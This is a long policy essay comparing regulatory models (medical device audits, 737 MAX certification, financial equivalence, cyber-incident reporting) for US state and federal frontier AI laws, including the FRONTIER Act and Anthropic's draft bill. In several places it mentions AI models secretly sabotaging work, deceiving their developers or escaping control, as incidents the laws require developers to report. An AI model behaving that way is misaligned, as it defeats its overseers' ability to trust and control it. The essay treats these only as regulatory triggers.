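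In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and too small to check it, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. The criticism dates from September, before METR's team started, and it is too sweeping, because METR had already told Anthropic that the company's February argument was inadequate. But the objection about revocation is strong, because a regulator that relied on METR's reports could lose them whenever Anthropic ended the arrangement.

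If Anthropic promised embedded access in its safety framework, California's SB 53 would require it to keep that promise. Anthropic could still withdraw the access by amending the framework, but it would have to publicly justify any material change.

For now, regulators can treat the embedded evaluators' reports as good evidence of the problems they describe and weak evidence that there are no others. A developer has little reason to let an evaluator exaggerate a fault, but it has more control over which faults the evaluator looks for.

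### The Medical Device Single Audit Program

Medical device regulators have relied on privately paid auditors for more than a decade. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, one audit of a manufacturer's quality system serves regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. The programme ran as a pilot from 2014 to 2016 and began full operation in 2017. Several thousand manufacturing sites now take part.

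The manufacturer chooses and pays an auditing organisation from those the regulators have approved, and the regulators' staff observe some of the audits. The auditor checks the manufacturer against ISO 13485, an international standard for quality systems, and against the additional requirements of each country where it sells its devices. Each three-year cycle starts with a full audit, followed by smaller audits in the second and third years.

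The auditors grade each fault from 1 to 5 under a common scheme, adding points if, for example, the manufacturer has released a defective device. An auditor who finds one grade 5 fault, or more than two at grade 4, must alert the regulators within five working days. Because the auditors all use the same scheme, a regulator in Brasília can interpret a report written for five governments without learning how a particular auditor judges seriousness.

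The regulators use the same audit report differently. Since January 2019, manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk class of device have needed a certificate from the programme to hold a Canadian licence. The FDA accepts the audit in place of its own routine inspections, but still inspects a factory when it suspects a problem. Neither regulator treats the audit as approval of a new device.

This design suits the firm-level part of AI regulation. California, New York and Illinois could approve a common list of auditors, agree on one core audit of security, incident handling and compliance with the framework, and add a short annex for each state. Because their laws are nearly identical, the annexes would be much shorter than those for medical devices. California and New York do not require an audit, so they would use the one that the developer already has to buy for Illinois. The three states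 could start with a common scale for grading faults, which needs no new legislation.

The programme offers less reassurance about safety. Its main achievement is to replace several inspections with one, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of the faults each approach catches. It also depends on a mature quality standard for devices, which ISO first published in 1996 and auditors had used for years before the pilot began. AI auditors have no equivalent standard for judging whether a developer's tests for dangerous capabilities are good enough.

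US state regulators also do not control who audits a frontier developer. Illinois requires auditors to have competence and technical expertise but does not license them. The FRONTIER Act would license its verifiers. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act. This would give verifiers a strong incentive to be thorough, which is needed because the bill also shields licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

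### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation authorities rely on one another's findings when they approve a product. The authority in the manufacturer's country certifies a new aircraft, and others usually focus on selected features when they validate that certificate. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017, and foreign authorities approved it largely on the basis of the FAA's work.

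A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor caused a flight control program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one.

Boeing had changed MCAS during development. The early design operated only at high speed and could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees. The final version also operated at low speed and could move the tail by 2.5 degrees each time it activated. Boeing admitted in a January 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about this change. The group left MCAS out of its training report, and airlines' manuals did not mention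 it.

The FAA's findings were therefore based partly on a system that Boeing no longer intended to sell, and the foreign authorities that used those findings relied on the same mistake. They had little chance of detecting it from the FAA's conclusions alone. An authority would have had a better chance if it had asked Boeing for a list of changes since the first safety assessment and tested the largest ones itself.

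After the second crash, other authorities acted without waiting for the FAA. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) did so on 12 March, a day before the FAA. EASA then told the FAA that it would approve Boeing's design changes itself and carry out its own, wider review.

The FAA allowed the Boeing 737 MAX to fly again on 18 November 2020. EASA followed on 27 January 2021, but on somewhat different terms. It let pilots silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, which the FAA had not accepted, and it temporarily banned one type of precision landing approach. Boeing also agreed to develop a third source of data on the aircraft's angle to the airflow. China did not clear the aircraft until December 2021. The separate reviews kept the aircraft out of service about ten weeks longer in Europe and a year longer in China,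 and EASA's review produced safety measures that the FAA's had not.

EASA still relied on the FAA's work for most aircraft and most parts, and spent its own effort on the features that could cause a crash. An AI regulator could do the same. If the AI Office relied on US tests of a model's hacking ability, it could accept the results for the tested weights, ask the developer to report every later change to training, tools and filters, and run its own tests on the changes most likely to make the model more dangerous.

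## Equivalence: compliance with one regime counting under another

Under an equivalence rule, complying with one regime counts as complying with another, so the second regulator must treat its own requirement as met. By contrast, when Europe's aviation regulator relied on American findings, it still decided for itself whether an aircraft could fly in Europe.

A federal agency and New York might both require a report after a dangerous incident. If New York recognises the federal rule as equivalent, a developer that satisfies the federal rule also satisfies New York's, even if New York's officials would have wanted more. The state judges the federal rule once, and that judgement covers every developer and every incident, so a mistake about the rule can do much more damage than a mistake about one report.

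### How the state clauses work

California, New York and Illinois have each put an equivalence clause in their frontier AI laws. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* finds the same basic procedure in all three:

1. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document with requirements "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's own.
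2. A developer that wants to use the federal route declares this to the agency.
3. The state then treats the developer as complying with state law to the extent that it meets the federal standard.
4. If the developer breaches the federal standard, it also breaches state law.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the agency designate a qualifying rule? | No | No | Yes, but with no deadline |
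| Form of designation | Regulation | Regulation | Notice on the agency's website |
| What the federal instrument must cover | Incident reports, with the aim of addressing catastrophic risk | Same | Incident reports, risk reduction and independent audits |
| State duties that federal compliance satisfies | Incident reports | Incident reports | The whole Act, read literally |
| Does the state get a copy of each federal report? | Not required | Yes, at the same time | Not required |
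| If the federal instrument stops qualifying | Agency must revoke the designation | Same | Agency must update its guidance |

California's clause, in the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, applies only to the section on incident reporting. The New York State Legislature limited its clause in the same way. A developer using the federal route would still need a framework and transparency reports in both states. Separate provisions would also still require it to send each state regular summaries of risk from internal use.

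The federal route would therefore save little work in these two states. An incident report contains only a few basic facts, and New York would still require a copy. California does not ask for a copy, so its officials might hear about an incident only if a federal agency told them. California's annual summary covers incidents its Office of Emergency Services has reviewed, so it could omit some of the most serious ones.

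A developer could be worse off after choosing the federal route. Suppose California designates a federal rule that requires reports within 24 hours, and a developer reports after 30 hours. Under California's own rule, it would have had 15 days to report to the state, so the delay would have broken only federal law. Because it declared that it would use the federal route, the delay also breaches California law. A cautious developer might therefore prefer to report separately under each law.

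Illinois offers developers more than California does. Under section 17 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, a developer that meets a designated federal standard counts as complying with "this Act", including its framework and annual audit requirements. This could spare the developer a second audit, which takes far more work than an incident report. California has no audit duty for a federal audit to satisfy. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 was dropped from SB 53.

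The Illinois clause is harder to use than California's or New York's because a federal instrument must meet all its conditions. The instrument must require incident reports and independent audits on terms at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and it must aim to reduce catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways. A federal rule that dealt only with incident reports could qualify in California and New York but not in Illinois.

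The limits of the Illinois clause are also unclear. A federal instrument can qualify without covering the Act's whistleblower protections, registration duty or annual fee. Read literally, the clause might excuse a developer from all three. A court would more likely hold that "to the extent" limits the exemption to matters the federal instrument covers, since the legislature is unlikely to have given up its whistleblower protections by implication.

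A breach of the designated federal standard also violates the Illinois Act, but the Act's penalty section lists only certain failures, such as a developer not reporting an incident, not having an audit or not following its own framework. If a developer broke a federal rule on model testing that its framework did not include, Illinois could find a violation but have no listed penalty for it.

### Whether any federal instrument qualifies

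No state appears to have designated a federal instrument yet. In September 2026, Morrison Foerster treated designation as still to come. In May 2026, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page linked to the state's reporting portal but mentioned no federal alternative. New York's law is not yet in force, although the state's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust had opened registration for developers by November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

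A federal instrument can qualify without being binding, because all three clauses accept guidance documents and cover instruments that "state" standards as well as those that impose them. Being voluntary therefore does not disqualify the current federal arrangements, though their content probably does.

As CSIS describes it, the pre-release framework under the June 2026 executive order concerns government access to models before release, whereas incident reports cover what goes wrong, often after release. Unless the unpublished text also sets standards for reporting incidents, the framework fails the first condition in every state. Secrecy would also be an obstacle in California and New York, where the agency has to designate by regulation. It could hardly explain to the public why a document they could not read was equivalent to state law. A developer could also be liable under state law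 for breaching a standard that nobody outside the process could check.

The White House Accord is at least public, and its outside audit brings it closer to the Illinois law than the pre-release framework is. But none of its four layers of control requires companies to report incidents to the government. It is also doubtful that a set of promises by six companies counts as a federal guidance document. The minimum standards due by 31 January 2027 could solve both problems if a federal agency published them as guidance and included incident reporting.

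Anthropic's June commitments to the Commerce Department include reporting malicious activity, but they bind only that company and set no general standard, so they don't qualify either.

The FRONTIER Act is a more plausible candidate, particularly for Illinois, because it would combine safety frameworks with outside audits. Its incident-reporting rules would still have to be at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A ten-day federal deadline, for instance, would be stricter than California's but much weaker than those in New York and Illinois. Compliance with the federal law could then count in California but not in the other two states.

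The clauses may matter in court even if no agency ever uses them. Morrison Foerster suggests they make judges less likely to find the state laws implicitly preempted by a future federal law, since the states have offered a way to ease the overlap. That argument is strongest when the federal rule is as strict as the state's. If Congress deliberately chose a looser rule, that rule would not qualify for designation, and a developer could still argue that the state was obstructing Congress's intent.

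### Why EU compliance does not count

All three clauses refer only to federal instruments, so a developer gets no credit under them for signing the EU's Code of Practice, even if it reports thoroughly to the AI Office.

Broader wording would not solve the problem for incident reports. The Code's ten-day deadline for reporting a death would satisfy California but not New York or Illinois. The Code also probably does not cover hidden sabotage by a model, which all three states can require a developer to report. A state could accept the Code for some kinds of incident and keep its own rule for the rest, if its law allowed this.

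A separate Illinois bill shows how a legislature could draft a clause that recognises EU rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* would protect developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they had published and followed a safety protocol and published a report on the model. A developer with a substantially similar protocol could meet those conditions by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice, or by signing a suitable testing agreement with a federal agency.

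This would be a generous form of equivalence. Agreeing to let a federal agency test its models would help protect a developer from liability, although the agreement does not show that the models passed. Agreeing to follow the EU's requirements is a more substantial commitment, but the bill does not specify who would decide whether a developer had kept it. The designation procedure in the enacted state laws is slower, but it requires an official to compare the two sets of requirements.

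The bill would also treat a developer as compliant if it followed another state's substantially similar framework. None of the three enacted clauses does this. New York could still accept an Illinois incident report with little risk, because the two states' reporting rules are almost identical. Equivalence between states would be easier to judge than equivalence with any existing federal instrument.

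The EU does not recognise compliance with the state laws either. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a provider can demonstrate compliance through an approved code of practice, and following a European harmonised standard will create a presumption of conformity once one exists. Both routes depend on documents produced under EU law. The EU covers more risks and demands much more evidence than the states do, so it would have little reason to accept reports written for the states in place of those it requires.

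### Comparing rules line by line or by outcome

To decide whether another regime is equivalent to its own, an agency can compare the two line by line, checking whether each of its own requirements has a counterpart that is at least as strict. Alternatively, it can check whether the other regime achieves the same result, even if by different means.

Under a strict line-by-line comparison, a federal rule is equivalent to a state rule only if the state rule permits every course of action that the federal rule permits, leaving aside which office receives the report. A developer that follows the federal rule would then already be doing everything the state rule requires, and equivalence would save it only the second filing. Under an outcome comparison, the federal rule can permit courses of action that the state rule forbids, as long as the public is equally well protected. Outcome comparison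 can therefore remove divergence as well as duplication, but it requires much more judgement.

A federal rule might require a report within five days of hackers stealing a model's weights. New York requires one within 72 hours, but the period starts only when the theft has caused an injury or death. The federal rule would fail a line-by-line comparison because its deadline is longer. But if the thieves first hurt someone two months after the theft, federal officials would have had their report for almost two months when New York's deadline began to run. A comparison of outcomes would therefore favour the federal rule for thefts and New York's for incidents that hurt people immediately.

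The state clauses do not specify which method of comparison to use. A "stricter" rule is one that passes a line-by-line comparison, while "substantially equivalent" allows a comparison of outcomes.

A similar choice has arisen in financial regulation. The GENIUS Act, the 2025 US law on stablecoins, lets smaller issuers of these digital currencies choose state supervision if the state's regime is substantially similar to the federal one. Law360's *States Concerned By Treasury's 'OCC-Centric' Stablecoin Plan* reports that state regulators want the Treasury to look beyond the standards of one federal banking agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, when it judges their regimes. If the Treasury measured every state against one agency's detailed rules, a state with a different but equally effective approach could find it hard to qualify.

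### The dispute over clearing houses

The United States and the EU spent years on equivalence when they tried to recognise each other's clearing houses. A clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller of a financial contract and pays if one of them defaults. It collects collateral, called margin, to protect itself. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments required traders to clear many more contracts, so the safety of clearing houses became a concern for both the United States and the EU.

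The EU's clearing law, which took effect in August 2012, let foreign clearing houses serve EU firms only if the European Commission had found their home country's rules equivalent. The Commission and the US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), announced a common path on derivatives rules in July 2013, but they could not agree on clearing houses. In October 2014 the Commission recognised the rules of Australia, Hong Kong, Japan and Singapore as equivalent, but not those of the United States.

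Margin on futures and other exchange-traded contracts was the main technical obstacle. EU clearing houses had to collect enough margin to cover two days of price movements, and US clearing houses only one. The Commission wanted US houses to cover two days as well. The CFTC replied that its rule was at least as protective for customers, because US houses had to collect margin on each customer's position separately. EU houses could offset the opposite positions of customers who shared an account.

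Both sides could have a point, as an example shows. Suppose a broker has one customer with 100 contracts that gain if the price rises and another with 80 that gain if it falls. The margin for one day is $1,000 per contract. If price movements on different days are independent, the margin for two days is about 1.41 times as much, because the typical size of a movement grows with the square root of time.

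| Positions | US method: one day, no offsetting | EU method: two days, with offsetting |
|---|---|---|
| Customers hold 100 and 80 contracts in opposite directions | 180 × $1,000 = $180,000 | 20 × $1,414 = about $28,000 |
| Customers hold 100 and 80 contracts in the same direction | 180 × $1,000 = $180,000 | 180 × $1,414 = about $255,000 |
| Broker holds 100 contracts for itself | 100 × $1,000 = $100,000 | 100 × $1,414 = about $141,000 |

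In practice, neither rule always required more from customers, although a line-by-line comparison would have found the US rule weaker because it used a one-day period and the EU rule used two days. The EU rule was stricter for the broker's own positions, because there were no other customer's positions to offset them.

European clearing houses with US customers had to register with the CFTC as well as answer to their home regulators. The two sides also disagreed about this supervision, with the European Commission wanting the CFTC to defer to European supervisors and the CFTC insisting on keeping its own oversight. Both had reason to settle, because without recognition of US clearing houses, European banks would have had to hold much more capital against their business with them. The Commission kept postponing that requirement while the talks continued.

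The European Commission and the CFTC reached agreement on 10 February 2016, three and a half years after the EU law took effect. The terms followed the pattern in the example. The EU accepted the US method for customers' positions, but US clearing houses that wanted recognition had to collect two days of margin on their members' own positions. They also had to limit sudden increases in margin during a crisis and hold enough resources to survive the default of their two largest members. The Commission exempted US agricultural contracts from these conditions. In return, the CFTC let European clearing houses meet some of its requirements by complying with the corresponding EU rules, although they stayed registered in the United States.

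Under the settlement, each side therefore accepted the other's rules only where the results were comparable and kept a condition of its own where they were not. The arrangement changed in 2019, when the EU amended its law to give its markets authority direct powers over foreign clearing houses important to the EU's financial stability.

AI regulators would find a similar agreement harder to reach because they have no measure comparable to margin. The margin negotiators could test both methods against years of price data and calculate how much each would have collected, but nobody can yet calculate how much each of two safety frameworks reduces the chance of a catastrophe. Incident reporting rules are easier to compare, because officials can check their deadlines, triggering events and required contents against each other. The narrow clauses in California and New York are therefore more workable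 than the Illinois clause, under which officials must decide whether a federal instrument mitigates catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way.

### Lessons from cyber-incident reports

American companies already have to report cyberattacks under many overlapping rules. In *Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting to the Federal Government*, a September 2023 report to Congress, the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal reporting requirements run by 22 agencies, and seven proposed rules that would add or change requirements. The rules differed in what counted as an incident, how soon a company had to report it and what the report had to contain.

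The department recommended a model definition of a reportable incident, a model reporting form and a standard deadline of 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. It also suggested that the government study a single portal for all reports. The recommendations did not change any rules, so each agency had to revise its own requirements, and some could not do so until Congress amended the underlying law.

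The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) includes an equivalence clause. The Act requires companies in critical industries to report major cyber incidents to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. A company is exempt if a law, regulation or contract already requires it to give another federal agency "substantially similar" information within a substantially similar time. The exemption applies only if CISA and the other agency have signed an agreement and set up a way to share the reports.

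Under CIRCIA, a company can report once because an agreement between the agencies ensures that both get the information. The state AI laws don't require such an agreement, and California and Illinois would benefit from requiring one. A developer that used the federal route in California would also report once, but the state's officials might not see the report. New York instead makes the developer send a copy, which is simpler than an agreement between governments and doesn't depend on a federal agency passing reports on.

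CIRCIA also shows how long equivalence can take to set up. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for the final one and moved its target to May 2026. Companies owe no reports under the Act until a final rule takes effect, so the exception is of no use before then. Even afterwards, CISA has to negotiate a separate agreement with each agency whose reports it wants to accept.

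CIRCIA itself would be a poor candidate for designation by the three states because it deals with cyber incidents, and a model that deceives its own developer may not cause one. It would probably cover the theft of a large developer's model weights even if the theft had not yet hurt anyone, and in that respect it is stricter than the state laws.

### Discretion, politics and weaker federal rules

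Morrison Foerster notes that the state clauses leave officials broad discretion. In California and New York, the agency does not have to consider a federal rule, and the clauses give developers no right to apply for a designation. Illinois has a stronger duty to designate on paper, but "substantially equivalent" is vague enough for the agency to reject almost any federal rule it dislikes. The legislatures could require agencies to decide within, say, six months of a federal rule taking effect and to publish a comparison for each condition. The agencies would still have to use judgement, but developers and courts could see how they had used it.

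Political disputes could also distort equivalence decisions. CSIS describes a December 2025 executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws. Officials in the targeted states would have to judge whether the same administration's rules were good enough. They might reject a sound rule out of hostility or accept a weak one to avoid a lawsuit.

The EU's treatment of Swiss stock exchanges shows that recognition can end for reasons unrelated to the quality of the rules. In December 2017 the Commission recognised the exchanges as equivalent for only one year and linked any extension to progress on a wider treaty with Switzerland. After one short extension, it let the recognition lapse in June 2019 without finding that Swiss market rules had worsened. Regular review dates are a common safeguard against outdated equivalence decisions, but here the review date gave the Commission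 a bargaining tool. A state could reduce that risk by allowing its agency to refuse renewal only if the federal rule no longer met the conditions in the statute.

Equivalence can also pull standards down, because developers will prefer the less demanding regime. A state can designate a federal rule only if that rule is substantially equivalent to its own or stricter, but the federal government can weaken the rule later. Suppose all three states have designated a federal rule with a 72-hour deadline, and on 1 March 2029 the federal agency extends the deadline to 30 days. A developer using the federal route discovers a serious incident on 10 March.

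California and New York must revoke their designations, but neither law sets a deadline, and repealing a regulation can take months. Until they act, the developer could argue that it may wait until 9 April to report. New York's copy would arrive no earlier, because the developer sends it at the same time as the federal report. The position in Illinois is worse. The agency must update its guidance, but the statute mentions deemed compliance ending only when the developer withdraws its declaration. The agency could reply that a rule that no longer meets the conditions is no longer a designated rule, but the legislature should have put that in the statute.

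The states can avoid most of this problem without new legislation by designating the federal rule as it stood on a particular date. A developer that reported after 30 days would then miss the 72-hour deadline in the designated version and breach state law. State officials would have to review each federal amendment before developers could benefit from it, which is more work but leaves no gap in protection.

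A federal agency can also weaken a rule by failing to enforce it. The clauses protect against this better than they protect against outright repeal, because a breach of the federal standard is also a breach of state law. California's attorney general could sue over a late report even if federal officials chose to ignore it. This only works if the states know about the incident, which is another reason for California and Illinois to require copies of reports.

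Revocation would also be hard on developers, who can switch back to state incident reports in a day but may need months to arrange an Illinois audit. The Act provides no transition period. The agency would need to give developers enough notice to hire an auditor, or it might hesitate to withdraw a designation it knew was outdated.

Partial designation would lower the stakes of each decision. Like the CFTC in 2016, a state could accept federal compliance for some requirements and keep the rest. Illinois, for example, might accept a federal audit of incident reporting but still require its own auditor to check whether the developer had followed its framework. Its current clause does not allow this because a federal instrument must meet every condition before it can be designated for any duty. The legislature would have to let the agency designate federal instruments for individual duties.

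## A single supervisor and the preemption of other rules

Equivalence leaves both sets of rules in force. A legislature can go further and reduce the number of authorities or rules. Politicians often call this "one regulator" or "one standard", but these phrases can refer to four different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Overlap it removes | Overlap it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A lead agency coordinates the others | Repeated requests and clashing timetables, if the others cooperate | Each agency keeps its own powers |
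| One supervisor oversees the whole firm | Duplicate examinations of security, governance and incident handling | Approvals of particular models under other laws |
| One authority has exclusive power over one kind of decision | Contradictory orders on that decision | Orders from other bodies on different grounds |
| A higher government preempts the rules of lower ones | Duplication, divergence and conflict involving the displaced rules | Overlap among the higher government's own agencies |

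In June 2026, a lead agency could have collected every federal question about GPT-5.6 into one list for OpenAI, but the Commerce Department would have kept its export powers and could still have restricted Anthropic's models. Only an exclusive power over releases would have prevented one part of the government from blocking a model that another had cleared. Preempting state rules would not have helped Anthropic, because no state was involved.

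None of the four arrangements binds the EU. Even if Congress put one official in charge of frontier AI and preempted every state law on the subject, a developer selling in Europe would still have to report to the AI Office.

### One official in the Commerce Department

The FRONTIER Act combines a central supervisor, an exclusive power and preemption. The U.S. House of Representatives text would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Commerce Secretary. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, write the rules for licensing outside verifiers, and define which changes to a model or framework trigger new duties. Developers would send their incident reports, registrations and summaries of risk from internal use to the Under Secretary's office.

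This would remove some uncertainty for developers, who would no longer have to guess whether California and New York disagree about what counts as a substantial modification.

Two different tests would still apply inside the department. Verifiers would weigh a model's benefits against its risks, but the test for suspending a model does not mention benefits, so a very useful model could pass verification and still face suspension. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary before suspending a model but would not need that official's agreement.

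Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but points out that the Under Secretary could raise but not lower the computing threshold of 10^26 operations. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing power than that, the federal duties would not apply to them. States could not impose their own reporting rules on those models, because the bill's limits on state law apply to AI models of any size.

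### Suspending a model under section 8

Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, and could then replace it with a final order supported by written findings.

| Date in 2028 | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The order takes effect |
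| 11 March | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 10 April | Last day for the Secretary to decide, if the developer applied on 11 March |
| 14 April | The Secretary issues a final order |
| 15 April | The provisional order would have lapsed, after 45 days |
| 13 July | The final order lapses after 90 days, unless the Secretary renews it |

The Secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing the provisional order, unless the danger was too urgent. Each renewal would need a new finding and could last up to 90 days, but the bill does not limit the number of renewals.

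The developer could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds until the Secretary had issued a final one. Fable was offline for almost three weeks in June 2026, so a similar episode under section 8 could end before a judge heard a challenge on any other grounds. Anthropic would still have been better off in some ways, because the order would have had to state what would end it. At a hearing, the Secretary would also have had to hand over the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supported it.

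The bill requires the Secretary to prepare a technical assessment before a final order only if the department has published methods for judging such risks. A Secretary who published no methods could therefore suspend a model without a technical assessment.

Unless the order provided otherwise, a suspension would also cover modified versions of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. A developer that uses one model to generate training data for the next could therefore have to halt its whole research programme. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations up to ten years in prison.

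The bill also leaves unclear how urgent the danger must be. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, the definition would let the Secretary act on a risk that exists today even if the harm is years away. A court might instead give more weight to the word "imminent" and to the section's title, which refers to emergency orders.

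### What other federal agencies could still do

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal body, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An order that broke this rule would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. The rule would apply whenever that risk was all or a "substantial part" of the ground for a restriction.

Section 8 would not preempt export controls imposed on other grounds. When Commerce restricted Fable and Mythos, it cited possible use by foreign military intelligence. Section 8 would probably apply if officials feared a cyberattack that could cause more than $1 billion in damage, but it would not apply if they feared that foreign spies would gain a general advantage. Anthropic could have cited David Sacks's talk of a "cyber weapon" as evidence that officials feared a catastrophe, but officials could avoid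 such language in the next export letter.

The exclusivity clause would therefore require the government to follow the section 8 procedure if it thought a model might soon kill thousands of people, but would let it use a private export letter, with no hearing, if it merely disliked foreign access. The Commerce Secretary controls both procedures and could choose the easier one. Congress could close this gap by making section 8 the only way to restrict a model's use inside the United States, whatever the reason, and letting export law govern transfers of the weights abroad.

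Procurement powers would survive too. The Pentagon could still set terms for its own copy of a model or refuse to buy it, and its supply-chain designation of Anthropic did not depend on a catastrophic risk. Informal pressure would be harder to address, because a right to sue over an unlawful restriction is of little use to a company that has decided to cooperate, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6.

### Which state rules section 9 would displace

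Section 9 would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and incident reports.

| State rule | Probable effect |
|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and model reports that developers must publish | Displaced |
| Illinois's annual audit | Displaced |
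| Incident reports to state agencies | Displaced |
| Registration in New York and Illinois | Probably displaced |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Probably kept |
| A duty to install a particular safeguard | Unclear |
| General laws on nuisance, unfair competition, privacy and civil rights | Kept |
| Laws protecting children from harmful uses of AI | Kept |
| Conditions on a state's own purchases | Kept |

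The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets. But all three would predate the Act, so the states could argue that the laws' duties are not "new". The word "enforce" suggests that the clause also covers existing laws, since a ban on adopting laws would have been enough to stop future ones. Congress could avoid years of litigation by naming the three laws in the text.

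The clause deals better with duplicated paperwork than with conflicting safeguards. A state law requiring a particular filter against biological weapons would not concern disclosure, audits or incident reports, and Section 9's list of preserved powers doesn't clearly protect it either. A developer facing incompatible state and federal safeguards would have to rely on the court-made tests for conflict and obstruction.

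Section 9 also has no start date, so it would apply as soon as the Act became law, while several federal duties would begin later. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, states could no longer enforce their incident-reporting rules, but the Under Secretary would have until 28 August to set up the federal reporting system. Developers would not need a federal framework or auditor until 1 March 2028. The largest developers would not need a licensed verifier until a year after the first suitable one received its licence. Congress could prevent this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement began.

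State attorneys general would keep a role in enforcement. Those who opted in would receive federal incident reports and could sue developers for breaking the federal rules, with penalties of up to $1 million for each day of a violation. But a suit by the US attorney general would block or pause a state's suit over the same violations. A cautious federal settlement could therefore prevent a state from seeking more.

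Section 9 would leave in place the general laws California relied on in its November suit against OpenAI, because they do not target AI developers. Any claim that depended on a breach of SB 53 would be more vulnerable to preemption.

### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the bill's test for blocking a model. The model must pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and that risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

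Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft displaces state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but it differs sharply on who can stop a model and how.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | The Commerce Secretary, with court review later | A federal court, at Commerce's request |
| How the court treats Commerce's view | It overturns a final order only if the order is arbitrary or unlawful | It decides every question for itself |
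| Who may act as an evaluator | Organisations that Commerce licenses | Organisations that register and certify themselves |
| Can Commerce set standards for evaluators? | Yes | No |
| Can other federal bodies suspend a model? | Yes, on grounds other than imminent catastrophic risk | No |
| Can a state suspend a model over catastrophic risk? | Possibly, under general state law | No |

Under Anthropic's draft AI bill, a judge in Washington, DC, would decide whether to block a model (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, 2026). The judge would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, users and the public (Hashim, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026). Nathan Calvin of Encode objects that the draft does not also tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Charlie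 Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.

Hashim's article is a critical opinion piece, but it credits the draft with good provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. It also explains the draft as a response to the administration's treatment of Anthropic. That seems plausible, since Anthropic lost two models because of a letter sent on a Friday afternoon and so has good reason to want a judge involved first.

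Requiring the government to go to court first protects developers better against abuse, but it could be too slow if attackers were already using a model. The FRONTIER Act lets the government act at once and then makes the developer wait up to 45 days before it can bring an ordinary court challenge. Congress could combine the two by letting the Secretary suspend a model immediately and requiring a judge to review the order within, say, ten days.

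An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies" and said it reflected proposals the company had made since June, according to Bot Mutiny. But *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reported that in June the company had urged Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. A law that displaces state audits and lets evaluators certify themselves would be hard to call rigorous. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company called its preemption wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

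The FRONTIER Act may also change. Kelley reported in August that, after the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, wanted to add language on containing models.

### The dispute over one national standard

The bill's sponsors present preemption as part of a bargain: developers accept stronger oversight in return for uniform rules. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Lori Trahan promises developers "a single, clear national standard". Many AI companies also favour preemption, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the White House has asked Congress to preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens".

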